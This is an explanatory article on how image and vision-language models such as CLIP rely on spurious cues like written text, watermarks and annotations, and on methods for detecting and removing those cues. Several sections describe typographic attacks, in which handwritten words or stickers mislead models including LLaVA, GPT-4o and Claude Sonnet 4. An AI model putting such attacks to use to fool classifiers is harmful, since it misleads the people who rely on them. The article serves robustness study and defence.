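CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet (*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, 2025). One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and another does the same for the text. Training makes a picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption than to that of another picture's caption. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. SimCLR, for example, crops and recolours each picture in two ways and learns to give both versions similar embeddings.

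Engineers can turn such a model into a classifier by freezing it and training a new last layer, as with other pre-trained networks. With CLIP, they can also embed the phrases "a photo of a teapot" and "a photo of a kettle" and choose the one whose embedding is more similar to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot classification* because it needs no labelled pictures.

A new last layer can ignore a watermark that the general model encodes, but the layer can use only what the embedding contains. If the embedding represents the writing clearly and the object poorly, the writing may be the best available cue. Zero-shot classification adds no new weights that could correct a reliance on writing.

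### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. In 2021 they found neurons in CLIP that respond to a thing, drawings of it and its written name. OpenAI describes one that responded to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the text "$$$".

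Such neurons make CLIP easy to mislead. CLIP classified a picture of a poodle as a "piggy bank" when dollar signs were added to it. The news site The Decoder describes two more of OpenAI's examples, in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture.

CLIP probably learned this because captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. Recognising those words helps match the picture with its caption. According to The Decoder, OpenAI thought the weakness was unique to CLIP and attributed it to training on text and pictures together.

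### Attributing similarity to pairs of regions

A heat map normally explains a class score, which a general image model doesn't have. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues instead explained why a model gives two pictures similar embeddings, measuring similarity as the dot product of the two embeddings (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

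Because of the multiplication, the similarity can't be divided among the regions of one picture alone. Writing in one X-ray adds to the similarity only if something in the other X-ray activates the same neurons. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) makes the same point about models that compare sentences. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore used *BiLRP*, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that gives a score to each *pair* of regions:

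score of regions i and j = Σₖ Rᵢₖ · R′ⱼₖ

Here Rᵢₖ is the relevance of region i in the first picture for the k-th number of its embedding, and R′ⱼₖ is the same for region j in the second picture. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and LRP divides them between the writing and the lungs as follows:

| | Writing, first X-ray | Lungs, first X-ray | Writing, second X-ray | Lungs, second X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
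| First number | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The embeddings are (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. Most of this comes from the two pieces of writing, which contribute 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. The two pairs of lungs contribute 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, and the remaining 2 comes from the lungs in the first X-ray paired with the writing in the second.

This matters for classification because we can rewrite a linear classifier's score as a weighted sum of similarities to its training pictures. Say a classifier scores a new X-ray by its similarity to a COVID-19 example minus its similarity to a healthy one. If these similarities are 5 and 3, the score is 2, and the classifier diagnoses COVID-19. If 4 of the 5 came from matching arrows, the score without them would be −2.

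Other methods explain similarity differently. In an example from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the wings bring the embeddings of a bee and a fly closer together, while the stripes push them apart. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues shift the embeddings along concept directions found by a sparse autoencoder and measure how the similarity changes.

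### Annotations on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They combined 342 COVID-19 radiographs and 193 others from a GitHub collection with 2,597 NIH radiographs, none of which showed COVID-19. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings.

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all the NIH test pictures correctly but diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub pictures. According to BiLRP, the similarity between two COVID-19 pictures came mainly from written annotations on both. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a page from the researchers' institute, traces this sensitivity to text back to CLIP.

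The evidence that writing caused the wrong diagnoses is weak. The 40% figure represents 10 of only 25 pictures, and the researchers don't report erasing the annotations to see whether the diagnoses changed. The embeddings also grouped the pictures more by collection than by diagnosis, so the classifier may have recognised the GitHub collection by its contrast or cropping as well as by its text, as in the earlier COVID-19 studies.

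### A logo on every truck

The researchers ran an intervention test with trucks, using eight ImageNet classes, including "garbage truck". They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of each of three general models and compared these classifiers with an ordinary network trained on labels. All four models had the same ResNet-50 design. BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity between images of garbage trucks depended on a text logo in the lower left corner, so the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures.

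The fish tests used 16 classes. Some of these fish often appear in the hands of the person who caught them, so the second test kept only pictures with people and weighted the classes more equally.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
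| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP's loss of 4.5 points is only 18 pictures, but the errors show where the loss came from. Of CLIP's 78 errors on pictures with the logo, 55% were predictions of "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other models. Anders and colleagues had found that the garbage truck watermark hardly affected VGG16, so a cue that is harmless to one network can mislead another on the same classes.

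The comparison also partly answers the criticism that heat maps merely mark whatever stands out. Although the logo was equally conspicuous for all the models, BiLRP marked it for CLIP but not for SimCLR or Barlow Twins, and only CLIP lost much accuracy.

The fish results are less clear because the researchers selected pictures instead of editing them. BiLRP marked faces for CLIP and bodies for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. But SimCLR's accuracy was just as low on fish without people (78.4%), and the network trained on labels did worse on those pictures (81.9%) than on pictures with people. The evidence is better for Barlow Twins, whose accuracy was clearly lower with people (75.6%) than without (81.1%). Over 70% of its errors on pictures with people involved fish often photographed with people, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

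Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such cues come less from the data than from the way the models learn. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, they suggest that a person in the centre of a picture stays visible in most crops, which makes two crops of the same picture easy to match. This is plausible, but CLIP differs from the other two in its training pictures as well as its method. Training all three on the same pictures would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the method.

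To correct CLIP, the researchers removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% on ordinary trucks and 85.0% on trucks with the logo. Removing 20 lowered both accuracies to 81.2%, presumably because some of those channels also helped to recognise trucks. Correcting the general model means that new classifiers built on it don't each need a separate repair.

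They also examined models that detect faulty products by comparing pictures of them with pictures of good ones. One model relied partly on fine pixel noise. When the researchers shrank the pictures with a better method that removed this noise, the model missed 26% of faults, up from 4%. Blurring all pictures before training largely solved the problem. The researchers describe their findings as the first of their kind in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported Clever Hans behaviour in this type of model.

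### Handwritten notes and newer models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) expanded the single demonstration with the apple and the "iPod" note into a test with 1,162 photographs. Each shows an object beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. For comparison, they covered the word with the note's colour, so that only the writing differed. The models had to choose between the object and the written word.

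| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 models trained on pictures and text, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when a written word was visible in the picture. CLIP chose the written word about two thirds of the time. Bigger models of this kind were not more robust, but the training data mattered a lot. Ten models with the same design but different training data ranged from 68% to 92% accuracy with the word visible.

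LLaVA connects the CLIP model in the first row to a language model that answers questions. The version with the larger language model was much harder to mislead, although both versions receive the same information from CLIP. This suggests that a later part of a system can make up for a weakness in the image model. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so their results don't describe the newest systems.

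Written text can still mislead newer image models. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that SigLIP 2 classified only 48% of ImageNet pictures correctly when a sticker in the middle named a different class. The sticker also covers part of the object, so the text may not have caused all the errors.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that cause errors when an image contains misleading text. They added wrong class names to pictures and trained linear probes to identify the words. Probes on the last layer were right more than 99% of the time. This showed only that CLIP encodes the words, so the researchers also ranked attention heads by how much of their attention fell on patches with writing. They then stopped the highest-ranked heads from adding information to the summary token, keeping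 only the changes that reduced the errors.

Switching off no more than about a tenth of the heads was enough. In one large model, this raised accuracy on the mislabelled pictures from 52% to 72% and lowered it on ordinary pictures by only 0.2 points. These heads clearly carried information about the writing that affected the answers, whereas in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's experiment, switching off up to three heads had no specific effect on X-rays with corner text. The head that responded most to text also showed higher attention on ordinary ImageNet pictures with watermarks or copyright tags.

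Hufe and colleagues found the same weakness in WhyLesionCLIP, a skin cancer detector based on a version of CLIP. Adding misleading words to the pictures lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the text heads raised it by up to 19.3%. This is stronger evidence than the PubMedCLIP results that a medical model can inherit reliance on text, because the researchers edited the pictures.

### Word meanings learned from images alone

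A model can learn what written words mean without captions. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They put each word on 96 background pictures, embedded each picture, and subtracted the embedding of the same picture with the letters scrambled into a texture. They then averaged the differences for each word and subtracted the average over all words, which gave a direction in embedding space for each word.

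In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten most similar words, compared with 55% for CLIP and at most 2% for DINOv2. In one of the two, the direction for a written name such as "tiger" also partly aligned with the one for photographs of tigers, with an average cosine of 0.23 across such pairs, about the same as for CLIP. DINOv2 showed no such link. The researchers don't know how DINOv3 learned what written words mean, but its training pictures come mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain text.

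This shows that DINOv3 encodes the meaning of written words, but it doesn't show that classifiers built on DINOv3 rely on those words. If a new classifier's weights for "tiger" align with the direction for tiger photographs, writing "tiger" on a picture of a dog should raise the "tiger" logit, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. Training such a classifier and adding the word to test images would settle whether this happens. The finding already makes it unsafe to assume that a model trained without captions ignores the meaning of text in images.

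### When writing is good evidence

Whether writing is a legitimate cue depends on what people use the classifier for, as with chest tubes in X-rays. The title on a book cover is usually the best evidence of which book it is, and the label on a jar may be the only visible difference between sugar and salt. The note on the apple is misleading because its word doesn't describe the apple.

The available answers can also cause part of the error. "Apple" and "iPod" each leave out half of the picture, while "an apple with a note saying iPod" describes it correctly. *SCAM*, however, explicitly asked the question-answering models which object the picture showed, so "taxi" was a wrong answer for a clock.

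A model can avoid this mistake without becoming worse at recognising text. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models made these systems harder to mislead and better at reading tests. Hufe and colleagues' repair instead reduces the influence of text, which suits a skin cancer detector better than a program that sorts books. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* describes an image model that takes a written instruction to represent the text in a picture or to ignore it, which suits programs that need to do both.

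## Removing a cue from a trained network

Hufe and colleagues made a skin cancer detector less sensitive to written words by switching off some of its attention heads. A repair like this is also an intervention that tests whether the network relies on a cue. If the network's decision depends on a watermark, and one direction in its activations encodes the watermark, deleting that direction should change the network's answers for watermarked pictures but not for others.

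Anders and colleagues developed two methods for removing a cue, together called *class artefact compensation*. One makes the cue useless and trains the network further, while the other deletes the cue's direction without any training.

### Adding the cue to every class

A watermark is a shortcut only while it is more common in one class than in others, so *augmentative* compensation adds it to pictures of all classes and continues training. A network that links the watermark to "carton" now misclassifies watermarked teapots, and training on these errors weakens the link. Adding a watermark is easier than erasing one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it.

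Anders and colleagues also tested the networks with the cue on every picture, because an ordinary test cannot show whether the repair worked. In an ordinary test, the watermark helps the network to recognise cartons, so a successful repair may even lower the measured accuracy.

The first experiment used the networks already trained on partly coloured handwritten digits. When every test digit was coloured, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, the same as a network that always gives one answer. After further training with the colour in all classes, every network scored about 99% on coloured digits, nearly as high as on ordinary ones.

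On ImageNet, the result depended on the cue. The researchers trained VGG16 further on 100 classes and compared it with a control network that had the same extra training on unaltered pictures. With Chinese characters on every test picture, the compensated network was clearly more accurate than the control. With the outlines of jigsaw pieces on every picture, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the compensated network still reached about 50%. The gain was slight for mannequin heads. It was close to zero for the garbage truck watermark, the Alibaba watermark and the rounded corners of some "stole" pictures, because these last three cues had hardly lowered accuracy in the first place.

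When a cue was hard to paste into a picture, the researchers added a concept activation vector to the activations at one layer. They trained only the later layers, because changing the earlier ones could alter what the vector represents. For the jigsaw outlines, this worked best at the input, and for the mannequin heads, at a deep layer. At the best layer, adding the vector to every test picture hardly lowered the compensated network's accuracy.

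But this test used the same vector as the training, so it shows only that the network had learned to ignore that vector, not that it had learned to ignore the cue itself. For example, pictures in the class "ocarina", a small wind instrument, contained a coloured pattern that the researchers wanted the network to ignore. The compensated network did far better than the control when they added the vector, yet its heat maps still marked much of the pattern, probably because the vector had not captured the pattern well.

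### Projecting the cue out of the activations

*Projective* compensation needs no training. It inserts a step after one layer that sets the cue's strength to its usual value in pictures without the cue:

new a = a − (v·a − v·z) v

Here, a is the list of activations, v is the cue's direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of pictures without the cue.

In the earlier example of a Chinese watermark, the direction was v = (0.6, 0.8). A watermarked picture with activations (5, 5) has a component along v of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If the average component in clean pictures is 1, the surplus is 6. Subtracting 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) from the activations gives (1.4, 0.2), whose component along v is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, the clean average.

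The effect of removing the watermark on a network's answer depends on the network's weights. If one network's "carton" logit is 2 times the first activation plus the second, removing the watermark lowers the logit from 15 to 3. If another network's logit is 4 times the first activation minus 3 times the second, it is 5 both before and after the removal. So only the first network relies on the watermark.

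The method assumes that the network represents everything else in directions at right angles to v. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Suppose the first neuron responds to cardboard as well as to the watermark. A plain cardboard box without a watermark has activations (5, 0), so its component along v is 3. The projection subtracts 2 of this as watermark, which changes the activations to (3.8, −1.6). If a class gives both neurons a weight of 1, its logit falls from 5 to 2.2.

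### Results on digits, skin and faces

On the coloured digits, projection made the networks more accurate when the researchers coloured all the test pictures, though the benefit varied a lot between colours. Projecting out a random direction instead made the networks considerably worse, so the improvement depended on choosing the right direction.

The evidence is weaker for the mannequin heads. After the researchers added the concept vector at layer 4, projection raised the average logit of the correct class from 0.48 to 0.87 and lowered that of "stole" from 0.53 to 0.11, close to their original values. However, removing a vector that was just added will restore the old values for almost any vector, whether or not it represents mannequin heads. On unaltered pictures, projection changed the average logits by at most 0.03.

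Removing a direction can improve a network's predictions even when the direction does not represent the cue. In the pictures used to train one network on skin lesions, coloured patches appear only beside harmless moles. Researchers first computed a direction for the patches directly from the pixels. Adding it lowered the probabilities of both "harmless mole" and the correct class, so it did not represent what the network had learned about patches. Even so, projecting it out raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83.

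The direction at layer 10 was more convincing. Adding it lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "harmless mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. In the examples shown of unaltered pictures with patches, projection reduced the relevance on the patches and increased it on the moles. This result is better evidence because the patches were real, but it rests on heat maps.

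The assumption about right angles seems to have failed on a set of face images. A network that classified people as male or female with 94% accuracy used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Adding the collar direction at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection then lowered it to 0.40, well below the original 0.51.

The heat maps suggest that this happened because projection also reduced the relevance of ears, which are often visible alongside collars in the pictures of men that the researchers used to compute the direction. In some pictures of women, the collar became more relevant. Projection corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones, but overall accuracy fell because 94% of the answers had been right to begin with.

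Anders and colleagues say that projection suppresses a cue without giving the network a chance to learn better ones, and this is true even if the projection is perfect.

### Five repairs with eight exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under harder conditions, with few pictures and a cue that nearly always agreed with the class:

- *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the last layer, on equally many pictures with and without the cue from each class.
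- *Group DRO* retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups of pictures with the most errors.
- *Projection* works as described above, but here the researchers also retrained the later layers briefly.
- *RR-ClArC* retrains the network with a penalty on the slope of its output along the cue's direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter a picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks the result. If only the cue has changed, the picture joins the training set with its old label.

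They used ResNet-18 and five image datasets. In the simplest, the network judges whether a small red square is bright or dark, and the cue is the brightness of the background. Two datasets use the same celebrity faces. In one, the task is to recognise a smile, and the planted cue is how bold a watermark is. In the other, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender. The two medical datasets show tissue that may contain breast cancer, with a colour cast that differs between two hospitals as the cue, and ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with the follicle's size as the cue.

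Each training set except the follicle set had 800 pictures, and another 200 were used to choose settings. In the "symmetric" version, 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other lacked it. That left 8 training pictures in each of the two rare groups, such as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. In the "asymmetric" version, half of one class had the cue, so only one group was rare.

The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. If a network uses only the cue, its accuracy is about 50% on the symmetric versions, because it gets the two common groups right and the two rare ones wrong.

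| Pictures | Before | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Projection | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
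| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine versions they tested, but it drew on knowledge that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. The method achieved nothing on the asymmetric tissue pictures, and the researchers could not find out why, since judging whether an altered picture of tissue is realistic takes an expert. On the symmetric smiles, where it did well, its accuracy for the worst of the four groups was still only 51%.

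Retraining the last layer often failed because the network had almost no errors to learn from. The researchers took the 32 balanced pictures for this step from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly because it had memorised the exceptions. The method's inventors recommend using new pictures, which would probably have helped. The method came second on the follicles, where each group had 93 pictures and the network still made mistakes on them.

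Projection and Group DRO were the only repairs that improved all nine versions. The study trained only one network per version, so differences of a few points between methods may not be meaningful.

### Finding the cue without labels

All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups pictures by their heat maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand because the automatic clustering methods failed.

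SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for the squares. For the smiles, it assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. In one tissue collection, it found a black bar across a few pictures instead of the colour cast, and it often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. The bar and the background colour may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but the labels were useless for removing the intended cue.

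Poor labels affected some repairs more than others. On the symmetric smiles, RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, while projection's fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%.

Choosing the settings was also difficult. The 200 pictures reserved for this included only two from each rare group, so the accuracy for such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The follicles had more pictures, but the version of projection chosen for them still reached only 76.6% accuracy on the test pictures. Computing the direction differently, with everything else the same, would have given 81.1%. Someone with little data may therefore be unable to tell that a repair is good.

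### Measuring the damage to other concepts

Zaigrajew and colleagues built SwordBench to measure what else a network loses when researchers delete a direction. They tested 16 ways of computing directions on three general image models: CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They kept each model fixed, deleted the direction from its final list of numbers, and passed the result to a small classifier.

Their projection is simpler than the one by Anders and colleagues because it sets the component along v to 0 rather than to its average in clean pictures. In the example above, (5, 5) would become (0.8, −0.6). This also removes the component along v that clean pictures normally have, which can do extra damage.

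SwordBench has three main measures of what a deletion does:

- *Collateral damage* is the accuracy lost on pictures that never had the cue. It should be 0.
- *Cross-concept robustness* is the share of a concept's detection AUC that survives when researchers delete the most harmful direction belonging to another concept. It should be 1.
- *Steering disparity* is the share of the accuracy lost to the cue that the deletion fails to recover. It should be 0.

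If a classifier gets 90% of clean pictures right, 60% of watermarked ones, and 84% of watermarked ones after the deletion, the disparity is (90 − 84) / (90 − 60) = 0.2. A disparity above 1 means the deletion has lowered accuracy on watermarked pictures.

The watermark tests used ten ImageNet classes. The researchers trained the classifiers on pictures that carried the watermark of their own class, so that the classifiers would rely on it, and then put the wrong watermark on test pictures. They evaluated the pairs of watermark and class that lowered accuracy most. DINOv2 was robust to the watermarks, so there was little to repair. The table shows two pairs for SigLIP, "husky" on cats and "church" on goldfish. It also shows the collateral damage for DINOv2 on faces, where the classifier had to tell men from women after the researchers deleted another attribute.

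| How the researchers computed the direction | Disparity, "husky" on cats | Disparity, "church" on goldfish | Damage on faces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.11 | 0.19 | 15.3 |
| Main direction of the differences within pairs | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Main direction of all the activations | 3.6 | 2.6 | 8.26 |

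Deleting the direction found by the linear classifier did almost no damage on faces but left much of the watermark's effect in place. Deleting the difference between averages removed more of the watermark's effect but did more damage on faces. The choice of pictures probably explains this. Men make up 99.8% of the training faces with a necktie, so the difference between the average face with a tie and the average face without one also captures the difference between men and women, which the network needs. The watermark pictures came in pairs that differed only in the watermark, so their average difference contained little else.

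The classifier's weights, in contrast, form a direction that detects the cue. This direction also worked poorly when Doumanoglou and colleagues used it to try to remove the word "rook" from the chess pictures.

Deleting a direction that contains nothing does no damage, so low damage does not prove that a repair was good. The smallest damage on faces, 0.01 points, came from a method based on a sparse autoencoder. But each of its directions was nearly identical to the direction for some other attribute, and its cross-concept robustness was only 0.62, compared with 0.97 for the linear classifier, so it is very unlikely to have been removing specific attributes. Zaigrajew and colleagues use only pairs of pictures with and without the cue to measure whether a removal succeeded, so the results on faces measure only side effects.

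Most of the directions for SigLIP perfectly detected noise and blur added to pictures, yet the best deletion recovered only 7% of the accuracy lost to noise and 19% of the accuracy lost to blur. Blur removes details of the object that no deletion can restore.

### What a failed removal can mean

A deletion that changes nothing is hard to interpret on its own, because the network may never have relied on the cue. Researchers should therefore first paste the cue into pictures and check that the network's answers change. If pasting the cue still changes the answers after the deletion, there are at least two possible explanations.

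One possibility is that the direction was wrong. The pictures with the cue may also have had something else in common, as the "stole" pictures with rounded corners did. Or the direction may detect the cue without matching its effect on the activations. Comparing pictures that differ only in the cue can reveal both errors, because it shows how the cue alone changes the activations.

Deleting a cue may also have no effect because the network holds a copy of it elsewhere. Suppose a watermark raises the "carton" logit by 2 through each of two directions, and a picture of a teapot needs a rise of only 1.5 to be classified as a carton. Deleting either direction leaves the answer wrong, so each looks unimportant, but deleting both corrects it. Later layers can also compensate for a change in an earlier one, which language model researchers call the *Hydra effect*. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid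 this compensation by working only on the final list of numbers.

To check whether the network still encodes the watermark in another direction, researchers can train a new detector on the activations after the deletion. If it finds the watermark, they can delete the new direction too and repeat until no linear detector succeeds. Each round risks more damage to other concepts and may be unnecessary, because a network can still encode a cue that no longer affects its answers. Researchers can reasonably stop once pasting the cue into images no longer changes the answers.

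Sometimes a network stops responding to the watermark but still does badly on new pictures. It may be relying on a second cue, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where balancing the objects beside the cars made the networks rely more on the background. Projection without retraining cannot teach a network a new shortcut, but it can make the network rely more on one it had already learned. Testing for this requires changing the other likely cues one at a time. If none of them affects the answers, the network may have learned too little about the object, in which case it will need more varied training pictures.
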